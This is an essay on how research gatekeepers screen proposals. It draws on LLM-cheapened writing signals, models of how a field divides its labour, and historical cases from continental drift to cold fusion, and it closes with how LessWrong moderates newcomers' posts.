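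The bar for reading a proposal is lower than the bar for endorsing one because reading a worthless proposal wastes two hours of one person's time, while endorsing it can misdirect many people for years. A gatekeeper who uses the same bar for both decisions will get one of them badly wrong. At 50 per cent, the gatekeeper would read none of the 107 proposals and miss the 8 good ones. At 2 per cent, the gatekeeper would endorse all 107, including the 99 worthless ones.

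### Signals that LLMs have made cheap

The skim in the example works only if good and bad proposals look different at a glance. For a long time they did, partly because writing took effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that if a signal takes able people less effort than it takes others, they will send more of it, and an observer can learn from it even when it has no value in itself. A long, fluent, well-organised proposal was such a signal, because someone who understood the subject could write one more easily than someone who did not.

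The best evidence that LLMs have weakened such signals comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short coding jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before LLMs, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job, but stopped doing so after LLMs spread. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

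Research papers show a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among papers with them. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and the reversal may not have lasted, since the models of that period were much weaker than today's. But fluent prose is unlikely to have regained its old value as a signal of quality.

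Losing this signal makes the flood of proposals worse. If the skim then passes 20 per cent of worthless proposals instead of 10, 998 proposals get through and only 0.8 per cent of them are valuable. The loss also makes some advice to alignment applicants out of date. In 2021 Wentworth told them that writing up their process mattered more than writing up their results, but an applicant can now generate a plausible account of a research process in minutes.

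When one signal becomes less informative, evaluators rely more on others. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the link between tailored cover letters and callbacks on the same website fell by 52 per cent after the site introduced an AI writing tool, and that employers turned to workers' job histories instead. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may likewise fall back on an author's pedigree and institution, which would hurt outsiders most because they have neither. Screeners could instead ask for things that are still hard to fake, such as an experiment that others can rerun or a live discussion of objections.

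### Gates that share an opinion

An author's reputation is visible at every gate, so gates that rely on it will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose four gates each reject half of the valuable work, and a proposal needs to pass only one of them. If their decisions are independent, about 6 per cent of the valuable work fails at all four (0.5⁴). If their decisions are identical, half of it does. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures such overlap by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. With four identical gates, the ratio for valuable work is 8.

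Independent gates also let in more bad work. If each of four gates passes 10 per cent of worthless proposals, 34 per cent of those proposals pass at least one, compared with 10 per cent when the gates' decisions all match. If a proposal must pass every gate, independence hurts good work, because only 6 per cent of it passes all four, compared with half when the decisions match. Independent gates therefore help an alignment researcher who can choose between a forum, a fund and a conference, but not one who needs a fellowship to get a grant and a grant to get a job.

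The comparison between 6 per cent and half also assumes that each gate admits everyone who meets a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of candidates go without whether employers agree or not. A firm whose favourite has already taken another job hires the next person on its list. So the arithmetic suits a forum with room for any number of posts better than a fund that will spend its whole budget anyway. For the fund, shared opinions mainly change who gets the money. Hedden and Raghavan think a shared method will tend to favour familiar candidates over unfamiliar ones, which is a drawback in a field that needs to explore. Gates that screen with the same LLM also risk making worse choices as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*,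 showed that this can happen when decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one of them alone.

Gates can also agree because reviewers copy one another. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the fourth person draws two blues and one red, but has heard three others say "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds. Together with the fourth person's marbles, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so red is already the better guess. The second announcement makes red slightly more likely. The fourth person therefore says "red", and so does everyone afterwards. All of them reason correctly, yet the group may be wrong, and the later announcements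 add almost no information. A funder who hears that three others have turned an applicant down is in much the same position, and should ask whether they judged the proposal independently.

### Why a field gains from unpopular approaches

Shared opinions do more damage if a field needs some of its members to work on approaches that most of them consider inferior. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued formally that fields often need this. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule with either of two methods, one of which everyone agrees is more promising. If each chemist picks that method, nobody tries the other, which may be the only one that works for this molecule.

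In one version of the model, a method used by *n* people succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* is how quickly extra workers help. Take 100 chemists, with *k* at 0.05 and *p* at 60 per cent for the better method and 20 per cent for the worse one. If all of them use the better method, they have a 60 per cent chance of success. If 39 switch to the worse one, the chance that someone succeeds rises to 74 per cent, because the last few dozen people were adding almost nothing to the crowded method. (Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both work, so their chances can be added.)

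Ambition can help divide chemists between methods. If the discoverer wins a prize, a chemist may prefer a less promising method with few rivals. With the same numbers, chemists stop switching once 15 have moved, and the chance of success is then 70 per cent. But some methods yield little until enough people use them, so a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, and they may all stay with the original method. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who could move a whole group at once. Similarly, a funder who supports one outsider for a few months may learn little about an approach that needs ten people.

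With these numbers, the best plan is to put nobody on the worse method if its *p* falls below about 0.4 per cent, so the model does not justify work on every unpopular idea. Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which is often untrue in conceptual alignment research. His argument still gives funders a reason to separate *believing* a theory from *pursuing* it. A field can gain when someone pursues a theory that most of its members disbelieve, so a funder can pay to test an idea it would not endorse.

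Kevin Zollman studied how long such disagreement should last. In his 2007 and 2010 models, researchers choose repeatedly between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each researcher uses whichever method looks better so far and sees the results of linked colleagues. In a group with many links, a run of unlucky results can lead everyone to drop the better method, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were right more often. Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to protect good ideas but eventually ends.

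Some philosophers took this as a reason for scientists to communicate less. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran Zollman's 2007 model, in which the two methods succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, with a wider range of settings. They found that fewer links help only under narrow conditions. In a group of six, when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, fewer links improved accuracy by only about two percentage points, and at 53 per cent the advantage disappeared. The advantage also shrank with larger groups and more data. With 100 researchers, fully linked groups found the right answer 99 per cent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Researchers linked only to two neighbours always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

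Transient diversity remained valuable across the models, and Zollman says in his later review that it matters only for hard problems. Alignment looks like one, with few researchers, little data and agendas that are difficult to tell apart. But Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a field can't know in advance which conditions it is in, and that real fields don't match the models closely. The safer lesson for alignment funders is to keep several agendas going for a while without keeping their researchers apart.

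### The missing numbers

No gatekeeper in alignment research appears to have published its base rate or the share of valuable proposals that its first screen misses. An acceptance rate doesn't reveal either figure, because a gatekeeper that accepts 5 per cent of proposals may be rejecting good work or accepting bad work. Gatekeepers could look for missed proposals by reading a random sample of the rejected ones in full, but the sample would have to be large. In the original pile, only 2 of the 893 rejected proposals are valuable, and a sample of 100 would have about a 79 per cent chance of missing both.

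Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment's gatekeepers make the same mistakes. Funders could start by comparing their lists of applicants and calculating the ratio that Bommasani and colleagues propose. A high ratio would not prove that the funders share a prejudice, because competent funders would also reject the same bad proposals. Kitcher's model requires an estimate of the returns to adding people to an unpopular agenda, and those returns are also unknown.

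Screening decisions depend heavily on the benefit of a valuable proposal and the harm of a bad endorsement, which may be impossible to measure while researchers disagree about what would make AI safe. If a valuable proposal is worth 1,000 hours instead of 100, the chance of being valuable that justifies reading a proposal falls from 2 per cent to 0.2. That is just low enough to justify reading all 4,960 proposals in the flooded pile in full, whereas at 100 hours even the 503 that passed the skim were not worth reading.

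## What other young fields excluded and what they let in

No gatekeeper in alignment research has measured its screening errors, so people who debate how strict the field should be often rely on historical examples. They can cite continental drift to argue for more openness to outsiders, or cold fusion to argue for stricter screening. Such cases are useful only if one considers what the gatekeepers could have known when they decided, which is often less than later accounts suggest.

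### Continental drift and the striped sea floor

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. His theory explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why distant continents share fossils. Geologists debated it widely in the 1920s, and most American geologists rejected it with some hostility. Geologists discussed several possible mechanisms for the drift. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock of the mantle carried the continents, which is close to the modern account. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes writes that the usual explanation for the rejection, that Wegener could not say what moved the continents, is false.

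Oreskes traces the rejection to commitments that American geologists had made before they read Wegener. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for evidence. They had a very successful model of how the crust floats on the mantle, which drift appeared to contradict. They also interpreted the past by analogy with the present, and that analogy would be unreliable if continents had moved between climates. These were respectable reasons, but the geologists did not apply them consistently. In the early 1930s, two eminent Americans tried to explain the shared fossils by proposing that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Their only evidence for the bridges was the fossils themselves, yet most of their colleagues accepted the proposal.

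New kinds of data reopened the question. In the 1950s British geophysicists found that old rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Around 1960 the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. At about the same time, Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff found long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism in a magnetic survey of the north-eastern Pacific, which they admitted they could not explain.

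Lawrence Morley, a geophysicist at the Geological Survey of Canada, saw how these findings fitted together. Lava takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. If the field reverses from time to time while new sea floor keeps forming and moving away from a ridge, the floor will carry stripes magnetized in alternating directions. In *The Zebra Pattern*, Morley reprints the short paper he sent to *Nature* in February 1963. He estimated that the field reverses about every half million years. One pair of stripes, about 35 kilometres wide, would then take a million years to form, so the floor would move about 3.5 centimetres a year. He suggested checking this by dating rocks at widely spaced points and counting the reversals between them, and he discussed a difficulty with the seismic evidence.

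*Nature* rejected the paper two months later, saying it had no room. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* kept it all summer, then rejected it too, with an anonymous referee's remark that the idea was more suitable "over martinis" than in the journal. On 7 September 1963, *Nature* published a paper by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge that proposed the same idea.

Morley thought expert reviewers had been protecting their own views, but other accounts give different reasons. Linda Hall Library's *Drummond Matthews* attributes *Nature*'s refusal to a lack of data, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* reports that both journals found the idea too speculative. A lack of data would explain why *Nature* accepted Vine and Matthews's paper but not Morley's, since they had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean, while he was interpreting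 other people's maps. If that was the reason, the editors were applying an ordinary standard, which led them to reject a correct explanation that included a way to test it.

The test came in 1966, when Walter Pitman, a graduate student at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, noticed in data from the ship *Eltanin* that the magnetic pattern on one side of a South Pacific ridge mirrored the pattern on the other. The symmetry was clear to nearly 500 kilometres from the ridge, according to Malinverno, whereas earlier profiles had shown it only to about 100. Pitman and his adviser presented the profile in April 1966 and still met doubters. By the following spring most of the profession had moved on to working out the consequences, as Morford (2016) recounts in *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*. Two years later, a drilling ship took cores at five places where Pitman had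 predicted the age of the sea floor, and the ages matched. Lamont's director, Maurice Ewing, had thought sea-floor spreading was wrong. According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *The Plate Tectonics Revolution*, he let his young scientists pursue it anyway and changed his mind when he saw the data.

Geologists took more than fifty years to accept continental drift and three to accept Morley's idea. The rejections of his paper hurt Morley more than they hurt geology. He lost most of the credit and soon left the field, but the idea reached print within weeks of his second rejection. Vine later told him that geologists did not receive the Cambridge paper well at first either. The longer rejection of drift probably did more harm, because it discouraged Americans from working on the question. The extent of that harm is hard to judge, since the magnetic data that settled the matter did not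 exist until the 1950s.

### Bell's theorem and the physicists who tested it

For many measurements, quantum mechanics predicts only the probability of each result. Einstein suspected that the theory was incomplete and that particles might carry *hidden variables*, unknown properties that fix each result in advance. By the 1950s most physicists thought that the theory's founders had settled this question or that it belonged to philosophy.

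John Bell, a particle physicist at CERN, showed in the mid-1960s that experimenters could test whether particles have properties that fix measurement results in advance. Suppose two particles fly apart and each is measured at a chosen angle. If they have such properties, and nothing done to one particle affects the other, the correlation between the results cannot exceed a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that at some angles it will. Few physicists noticed Bell's theorem. Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, found that only three papers cited it before 1969, one by Bell himself and two by authors who had misunderstood it.

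Leading journals were wary of work on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The historian David Kaiser reports that Samuel Goudsmit, long the editor of the *Physical Review*, told referees to reject papers on the subject unless they made quantitative predictions for new experiments. That rule excluded much of the discussion but allowed tests of Bell's theorem. In 1969 *Physical Review Letters* published a proposal by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt to test the theorem with pairs of photons, and in 1972 it published the first result. Much of the other discussion took place in *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed newsletter that a Swiss association mailed to a list of interested people. It published 36 issues between 1973 and 1984 without ordinary refereeing, with contributions from Bell, Shimony and about 60 others. Shimony later praised it for letting people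 make speculative ideas public and answer each other quickly.

Hiring committees were harder to get past. Clauser could do the first experiment only because Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, gave him a job. According to *The Laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics 2022. Some personal memories* (2023), the job was split evenly between this project and Townes's radio astronomy. Another Berkeley physicist, Eugene Commins, called the experiment worthless. Clauser recalls that his former adviser wrote to prospective employers warning them not to hire him for such "junk science", and a 1972 letter shows that the head of one physics department asked whether his work was real physics. He never got a professorship. Freire points out that American physics was also short of jobs in those years, so prejudice may not be the whole explanation. When a writer asked several of the experimenters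 whether the work had harmed their careers, each said "no", though the letters Freire found suggest otherwise in Clauser's case.

The first experiments gave conflicting results. Clauser and Stuart Freedman counted photons for about 200 hours at Berkeley and found a correlation above Bell's limit, as quantum mechanics predicts. At Harvard, Holt and Francis Pipkin found a correlation below the limit. They distrusted their result, largely because quantum mechanics had been successful elsewhere, but they could not find an error and never published. Clauser then repeated their experiment and, after 412 hours, found a correlation about four standard errors above the limit. Edward Fry and Randall Thompson, using a new kind of laser, reached the same conclusion with 80 minutes of data. Physicists who met at Erice in Sicily in 1976 took these two results as a turning point. In 1982 Alain Aspect's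 group in France exceeded the limit by more than forty standard errors. Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in 2022, half a century after the first experiment.

Clauser had hoped to overthrow quantum mechanics, and Shimony had put the odds against that at a million to one. The experiment instead confirmed the theory's prediction, as the colleagues who called it pointless had expected, so the common account of Clauser as a stubborn outsider who was right is misleading. Those colleagues were wrong to think that nobody would learn anything from the confirmation. It established that no local hidden-variable theory could be correct and gave later researchers an effect to use in quantum cryptography and computing. A reviewer who estimated only whether Clauser's hypothesis was true would have had good reason to turn him down.

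### A wrong paper that was worth publishing

In 1981 *Foundations of Physics* received a paper by Nick Herbert describing a way to send messages faster than light, which relativity forbids. Herbert had no academic post, gave a box number in Boulder Creek, California, as his address, and thanked the Esalen Institute, a centre of the counterculture. According to *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (2017), most editors would have rejected such a paper at once.

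Herbert's scheme starts with a pair of entangled photons, one held by Alice and the other by Bob. Alice can measure the polarisation of hers along either the horizontal and vertical directions or the two diagonals. Her choice determines which kind of state Bob's photon is in afterwards, but he cannot identify the kind from a single photon. Herbert proposed that Bob run his photon through a laser that would make many copies. Bob could then measure some copies along each pair of directions and work out what Alice had chosen, however far away she was.

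The journal sent the paper to two referees, who both knew it was wrong. GianCarlo Ghirardi recommended rejection and explained why the copying must fail. If a machine perfectly copies horizontal photons (H) and vertical photons (V), it turns H into HH and V into VV. A diagonal photon is the combination (H + V)/√2. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn it into (HH + VV)/√2. Two diagonal photons would be (HH + HV + VH + VV)/2, which is a different state, so the machine cannot copy diagonal photons. Physicists now call this result the no-cloning theorem, and it underlies the security of quantum cryptography.

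Asher Peres, the other referee, recommended publication. In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* (2002), Peres says he told the editor that the paper was obviously wrong but that finding the error would lead to significant progress. The journal printed it in 1982. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, published the no-cloning theorem the same year. Ghirardi had found the argument first but had put it in an anonymous report that hardly anybody could read. *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) gives his account.

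Peres's decision worked because the mistake was specific and hard to find. He could see that the conclusion was false, but at first he could not say which step failed, and he expected other physicists to want to know. Most wrong papers have errors that teach nobody anything. Herbert's paper gave physicists a reason to care about the theorem, but it was not necessary for the proof. James Park had already proved a version in 1970, also in *Foundations of Physics*, and almost nobody noticed.

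Peres mentions another paper from the same period that did not find such a referee. Around 1970 Stephen Wiesner submitted a founding paper of quantum cryptography to a journal of information theory, which promptly rejected it because computer scientists could not follow the physics. It appeared in a newsletter in 1983. Reviewers don't have to be hostile to an idea to reject it this way, and alignment proposals that borrow from economics, philosophy or biology run the same risk.

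### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water so that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, collected inside a palladium electrode. They said the cell gave off more heat than the current supplied and that only fusion could explain the extra heat. They avoided the journals' scrutiny by going to the press, and gained the world's attention before other scientists had seen a proper account of the method.

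Physicists had a strong theoretical objection. Deuterium fusion normally releases neutrons, and on the scale claimed it would have released enough to kill anyone standing near the cell. But the apparatus was cheap, so laboratories around the world also tried the experiment. Several reported success, and some soon retracted their claims. A group at Georgia Tech found that its neutron detector had been responding to warmth. On 1 May a Caltech team told a meeting of the American Physical Society that it had found neither neutrons nor excess heat, and that mistakes in measuring heat could explain the original claim.

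In November 1989, a panel appointed by the US Department of Energy reported that it had found no persuasive evidence that the heat reported in cold fusion experiments came from fusion. It advised against a special research programme or new centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through the usual channels. The panel sensibly separated endorsing a claim from letting people examine it. In practice, though, cold fusion became a subject that few scientists could work on without damaging their reputation.

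In 2015, a group of about 30 researchers funded by Google began investigating whether that had been a mistake. They reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect. They had trouble packing as much deuterium into palladium as believers say the effect requires, so a determined believer can still dismiss the result. The project did produce better instruments and new knowledge of metals that contain a lot of hydrogen. One of its members, Curtis Berlinguette, has since raised the rate of fusion in a palladium target by using electricity to load it with deuterium. Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that this does not vindicate the Utah claim, because the apparatus fires deuterium ions at the target and was already producing fusion.

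Cold fusion received undeserved attention, but other laboratories corrected the mistake in about six weeks. The thirty years of neglect that followed seem to have done little harm, although nobody could have been confident of that without the later experiments.

### Parapsychology

Parapsychologists, who study claimed abilities such as telepathy and precognition, founded a professional body, the Parapsychological Association, in 1957. According to Mindfield's *The PA-AAAS Issue*, it applied without success in 1963, 1967 and 1968 to join the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the largest general scientific society in the United States. The AAAS committee that considered the 1967 application recommended acceptance, saying that it wished to encourage research without implying that anyone had proved extrasensory perception, but the board refused to put it to a vote. In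 1969 the council voted to admit the association after the anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that parapsychologists used statistics, blinding and other standard methods, and that scientists had often investigated things the establishment did not believe in.

Ten years later, the physicist John Wheeler asked the AAAS to expel the Parapsychological Association. The New York Review of Books printed his appeal, in which he proposed that the AAAS require "one or two or three battle-tested findings" as a condition of membership. He objected to giving the research an air of legitimacy, but he did not want to stop anyone from doing it. His campaign failed, and Psi Encyclopedia's *Parapsychological Association (PA)* still lists the group as an affiliate.

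Mead asked whether parapsychologists worked as scientists do, which many did, whereas Wheeler asked what they had found. Parapsychologists reply that their results replicate no worse than those of psychology, and Mindfield repeats this defence. Psychology has had serious trouble with replication, but it also has effects that a teacher can reproduce in a classroom, such as the delay when people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Parapsychologists have found no such effect in about ninety years of experiments.

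Such effects tend to disappear, as a recent example shows. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported in a leading journal that students could guess which of two curtains hid an erotic picture before a computer had chosen the position. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a design that a panel of believers and sceptics had agreed in advance. More than 2,000 participants at ten laboratories were right 49.9 per cent of the time.

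Admitting a group because of its methods is therefore risky, even when the methods are good. Controls and statistics help test whether an effect exists, but using them does not show that it does. If an alignment gatekeeper rewards pre-registration, large samples and careful statistics without asking what the work has established, they could support a field like this for a long time.

The histories of parapsychology and quantum foundations also overlap, which made both harder to judge. Herbert belonged to a group of Californian physicists who took Bell's theorem as an explanation of telepathy, and Olivier Costa de Beauregard, who wrote in *Epistemological Letters*, spoke at a conference on quantum physics and parapsychology in 1974. A reviewer who judged Bell's theorem by its admirers would have dismissed it. Wheeler complained that no subject attracted believers in the paranormal more than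 quantum measurement, but he took quantum foundations seriously and supplied the title of the 1982 paper by Wootters and Zurek that answered Herbert.

### Consciousness science and tests that rivals agree on

Of these fields, consciousness science is probably the most like conceptual alignment research. Its researchers disagree about what they are trying to explain and cannot measure consciousness directly. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It equates consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts, taken as a whole, constrain one another's states, which implies that some simple arrangements of inactive circuits would be conscious. In global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing an important part.

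In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Reporters had described it as a leading theory of consciousness that had done well in a new experiment. The signatories objected that the experiment had tested only some predictions made by certain supporters, and that these predictions did not follow from the theory's central claims. They also worried about the theory's influence on decisions about coma patients, abortion and AI. Others in the field, including many who doubted the theory, thought the accusation was out of proportion. The philosopher David Chalmers compared it to using a nuclear bomb in a regional dispute. In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller version of the critics' argument with replies from the theory's defenders, who said that the theory makes testable predictions and that its strange consequences are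 no reason to call it unscientific.

The letter was an attempt to screen out work where no screening process existed. No editor or funder had asked the signatories for their judgment, and they could not exclude anyone directly, but editors and funders notice the word "pseudoscience". Their narrower complaint was reasonable, and they could have made it without the label.

The experiment they were complaining about was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with rival views design a test together and say beforehand which results would count against each of them. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories not committed to either theory, ran it and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theorists had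 predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

Each side got some predictions right. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the researchers did not find the predicted sustained synchronisation there. The prefrontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing people were seeing, but not about which way it was facing, and the second burst of activity expected when the picture disappeared was mostly absent. Neither group gave up its theory. Workspace theorists, for instance, suggested that the second burst was mostly missing because people may pay little attention to a picture's disappearance.

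After more than five years, the collaboration had not settled the dispute. Its main achievement was to make theorists commit to predictions in public, so that the failed ones are on record and theorists can't easily say later that they expected the result. Lakatos wanted this kind of record for young research programmes. The method's main weakness, which the open letter points to, is that rivals may agree to test whatever is easy to measure and leave the central claims untested.

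That weakness would matter in alignment, where rival agendas often lead to different predictions only about systems that nobody can test yet. Researchers from two agendas could still agree on what each side expects from the next generation of models. They would also have to agree, before seeing the results, on how much a failed prediction would count against an agenda. The first proposal to test Bell's theorem with photons met some of these conditions. Its authors included members of both experimental teams. The authors disagreed about what they would find, but they specified the angles at which hidden variables and quantum mechanics conflict most. The teams got opposite results, but everyone agreed on what the experiment was for.

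### What people could have known at the time

Credentials would not have separated the ideas that succeeded from those that failed. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, while Clauser was a postdoctoral researcher and Wegener was a meteorologist writing about geology. Judging ideas by whether they fitted accepted theory would not have been enough either, because that test was right about cold fusion and the outcome of Clauser's experiments but wrong about continental drift.

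Testability mainly affected how quickly each dispute ended. Lawrence Morley's correct explanation of the magnetic stripes on the seafloor was testable, but so was cold fusion, which is why cold fusion collapsed so fast. If an alignment proposal is testable, a mistake in it will probably be easy to correct, but reviewers still know little about whether the proposal is right.

Accepted and excluded claims differed most clearly in how the evidence changed with further testing. The known symmetry of the magnetic stripes grew from 100 kilometres to 500. The results of the Bell experiments were modest at first and became overwhelming as the equipment improved. Excess heat and precognition became harder to find as experimenters tightened their controls. Scientists could see these trends before the disputes were settled. But a trend takes several experiments to appear, and someone has to allow and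 fund them first. In 1974, there was one good photon experiment on each side, and physicists who trusted quantum mechanics were relying on its general record.

Before follow-up results exist, a reviewer can still check whether a proposal tells other researchers how to test it. Morley specified which rocks to date, and Clauser and his colleagues specified which angles to measure. Fleischmann and Pons announced their result with so few details that some laboratories had to work from press photographs and faxed copies of a draft.

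Wegener is harder to classify. He assembled a great deal of evidence, and supporters such as Holmes and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit added to it. But when he tried to measure drift directly, he found Greenland moving by metres a year, which is far too fast. A reader in 1930 could reasonably have declined to believe in drift, but would have had much less reason to call it bad science or to discourage a student from working on it. In Kitcher's terms, the American geologists misjudged what was worth pursuing more than what to believe.

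### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these cases because of how they ended. Morley's rejection is famous because he was right and because two other people soon published the same idea. If he had been wrong, the referee's joke about martinis would have been fair, and nobody would have repeated it. Editors at the same journals must have rejected many other speculative papers in 1963, and we can't tell from Morley's case how many of those deserved it. Even a review process that rarely rejected good work would produce a few memorable stories like his over fifty years.

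Historians can't find a good idea if a referee rejected it, its author gave up and nobody had it again. They know about Park's overlooked proof only because other people proved the theorem again and someone later looked for earlier versions. Wiesner's paper survived because colleagues who knew about it built on it and helped make it known. Counting famous mistakes could therefore make gatekeeping look either worse or better than it is, and there is no obvious way to tell which.

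The surviving accounts also come largely from people who were later vindicated, and memories change. In his memoir, Morley quotes the referee as mentioning martinis, but in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986), he has the same referee recommending a cocktail party. Clauser has often described how Richard Feynman dismissed him, and told Caltech that Feynman was highly offended by the experiment. But Fry recalled that Feynman reacted well when Fry described his plans for a similar test in 1974. Both memories may be accurate, since by then there were conflicting results to explain. Someone who heard only Clauser's story would think Feynman had been more rigid than he was.

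Hindsight also affects how we judge the failures. Many competent chemists thought cold fusion deserved a few weeks of work, although the missing neutrons now seem reason enough to have rejected it on the first day. The chemists were probably right, since the test was cheap and success would have been enormously valuable.

To learn how often a journal or funder wrongly rejects good work, a historian would have to trace what became of every proposal it refused in a given year, including the dull ones. That would at least give the total number of rejections to compare the mistakes against. It would still miss the people who heard what had happened to someone like Clauser and decided not to apply.

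## How alignment forums admit and reject posts

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers post and many unknown people first try to join them. The moderators check a newcomer's first submission before it appears on the site. Since 2023, they have posted the submissions they reject on a public page, usually with a reason. Historians of other young fields seldom have such a record.

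### From submission to verdict

Software estimates how likely it is that an LLM wrote a newcomer's post and rejects any post above a set score. A moderator looks at the rest. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a 2025 announcement, one moderator described trying to spend only a few minutes on each new user. If the moderator approves the post, it goes live and readers vote it up or down. If not, the author gets a message with one or more standard reasons, and the post goes on the public list.

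The moderators published many of those reasons in 2023, in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. They reject posts about AI that are poor or elementary. They also reject posts that ignore earlier discussion of the topic, don't make their point clear in the opening paragraphs, or draw conclusions that don't follow from their premises. They expect authors to have certain reasoning habits, such as defining terms and stating how uncertain they are, and reject those who lack them. They also reject gratuitously offensive posts and may reject blog posts written for a different audience. They told one rejected author that the post fell short of the standard for AI content and that it wasn't clear a person had written it. They suggested trying again with a short post built around the strongest argument.

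Most of these reasons concern how an author argues, whatever the conclusion. The one about earlier discussion is close to the question philosophers of pseudoscience recommend asking about how an author has responded to objections. It is probably also the reason most likely to exclude a competent outsider, such as an economist or biologist who may have a good argument but not know that the forum has discussed the subject for years.

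Authors who disagree with a rejection can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation. Moderators check newcomers' comments as well as their posts, so all three options go through the moderators for someone with no approved posts.

Moderators can also use rate limits to restrict how often existing users post or comment. In *LW moderation* (2023), the moderator Ruby explained that the team had introduced these limits because even temporary bans felt so drastic that they rarely used them. Ruby worried that some limits amounted to "80% of a ban" without feeling that way to the moderators, and wondered whether ten comments a week would be better than one a day, since a user could spend all ten on one conversation. In a comment on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, another moderator proposed starting every user at one comment a day and one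 post a week. The team was still discussing the proposal and may never have adopted those figures. Some automatic limits were still in use in 2025, when a moderator said that the team sometimes let doubtful contributions in and relied on the limits to contain the damage.

### A standard that rises with the number of newcomers

The present system dates from the spring of 2023, when growing public interest in AI brought many new users to the site. Ruby described the moderators' problem as a trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections, in which a moderator with a fixed amount of skill can reduce one only by allowing more of the other. Ruby ranked contributions from level 0 (spam) to level 7 (the work of the very best researchers). At level 2 a post was earnest or written well enough, at level 3 it was not too wrong or confused, and at level 4 it went beyond introductory questions.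 Until then the moderators had approved nearly everything from level 2 up, though they often downvoted what they had just approved. They planned to set the bar between levels 2.5 and 4, and to raise it if many more people came.

Moderators skim posts more strictly when they receive many submissions, so a post rejected in a busy month might have been accepted in a quieter one.

Ruby objected to letting every post through and leaving readers to judge by voting, because many people have wasted time on a bad post by the time its score reaches minus 20. The post also keeps appearing in searches and lists of recent discussion. But Ruby had already made mistakes that others caught, and was uneasy about a few people deciding in private. The compromise was for moderators to reject more posts but list them publicly, so that anyone could search the rejects for good posts or check whether the team was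 turning people away for disagreeing with it. The list can embarrass authors, but one newcomer who had found early downvotes jarring still preferred the idea, and asked for a clear rejection instead of "a death by a thousand cuts".

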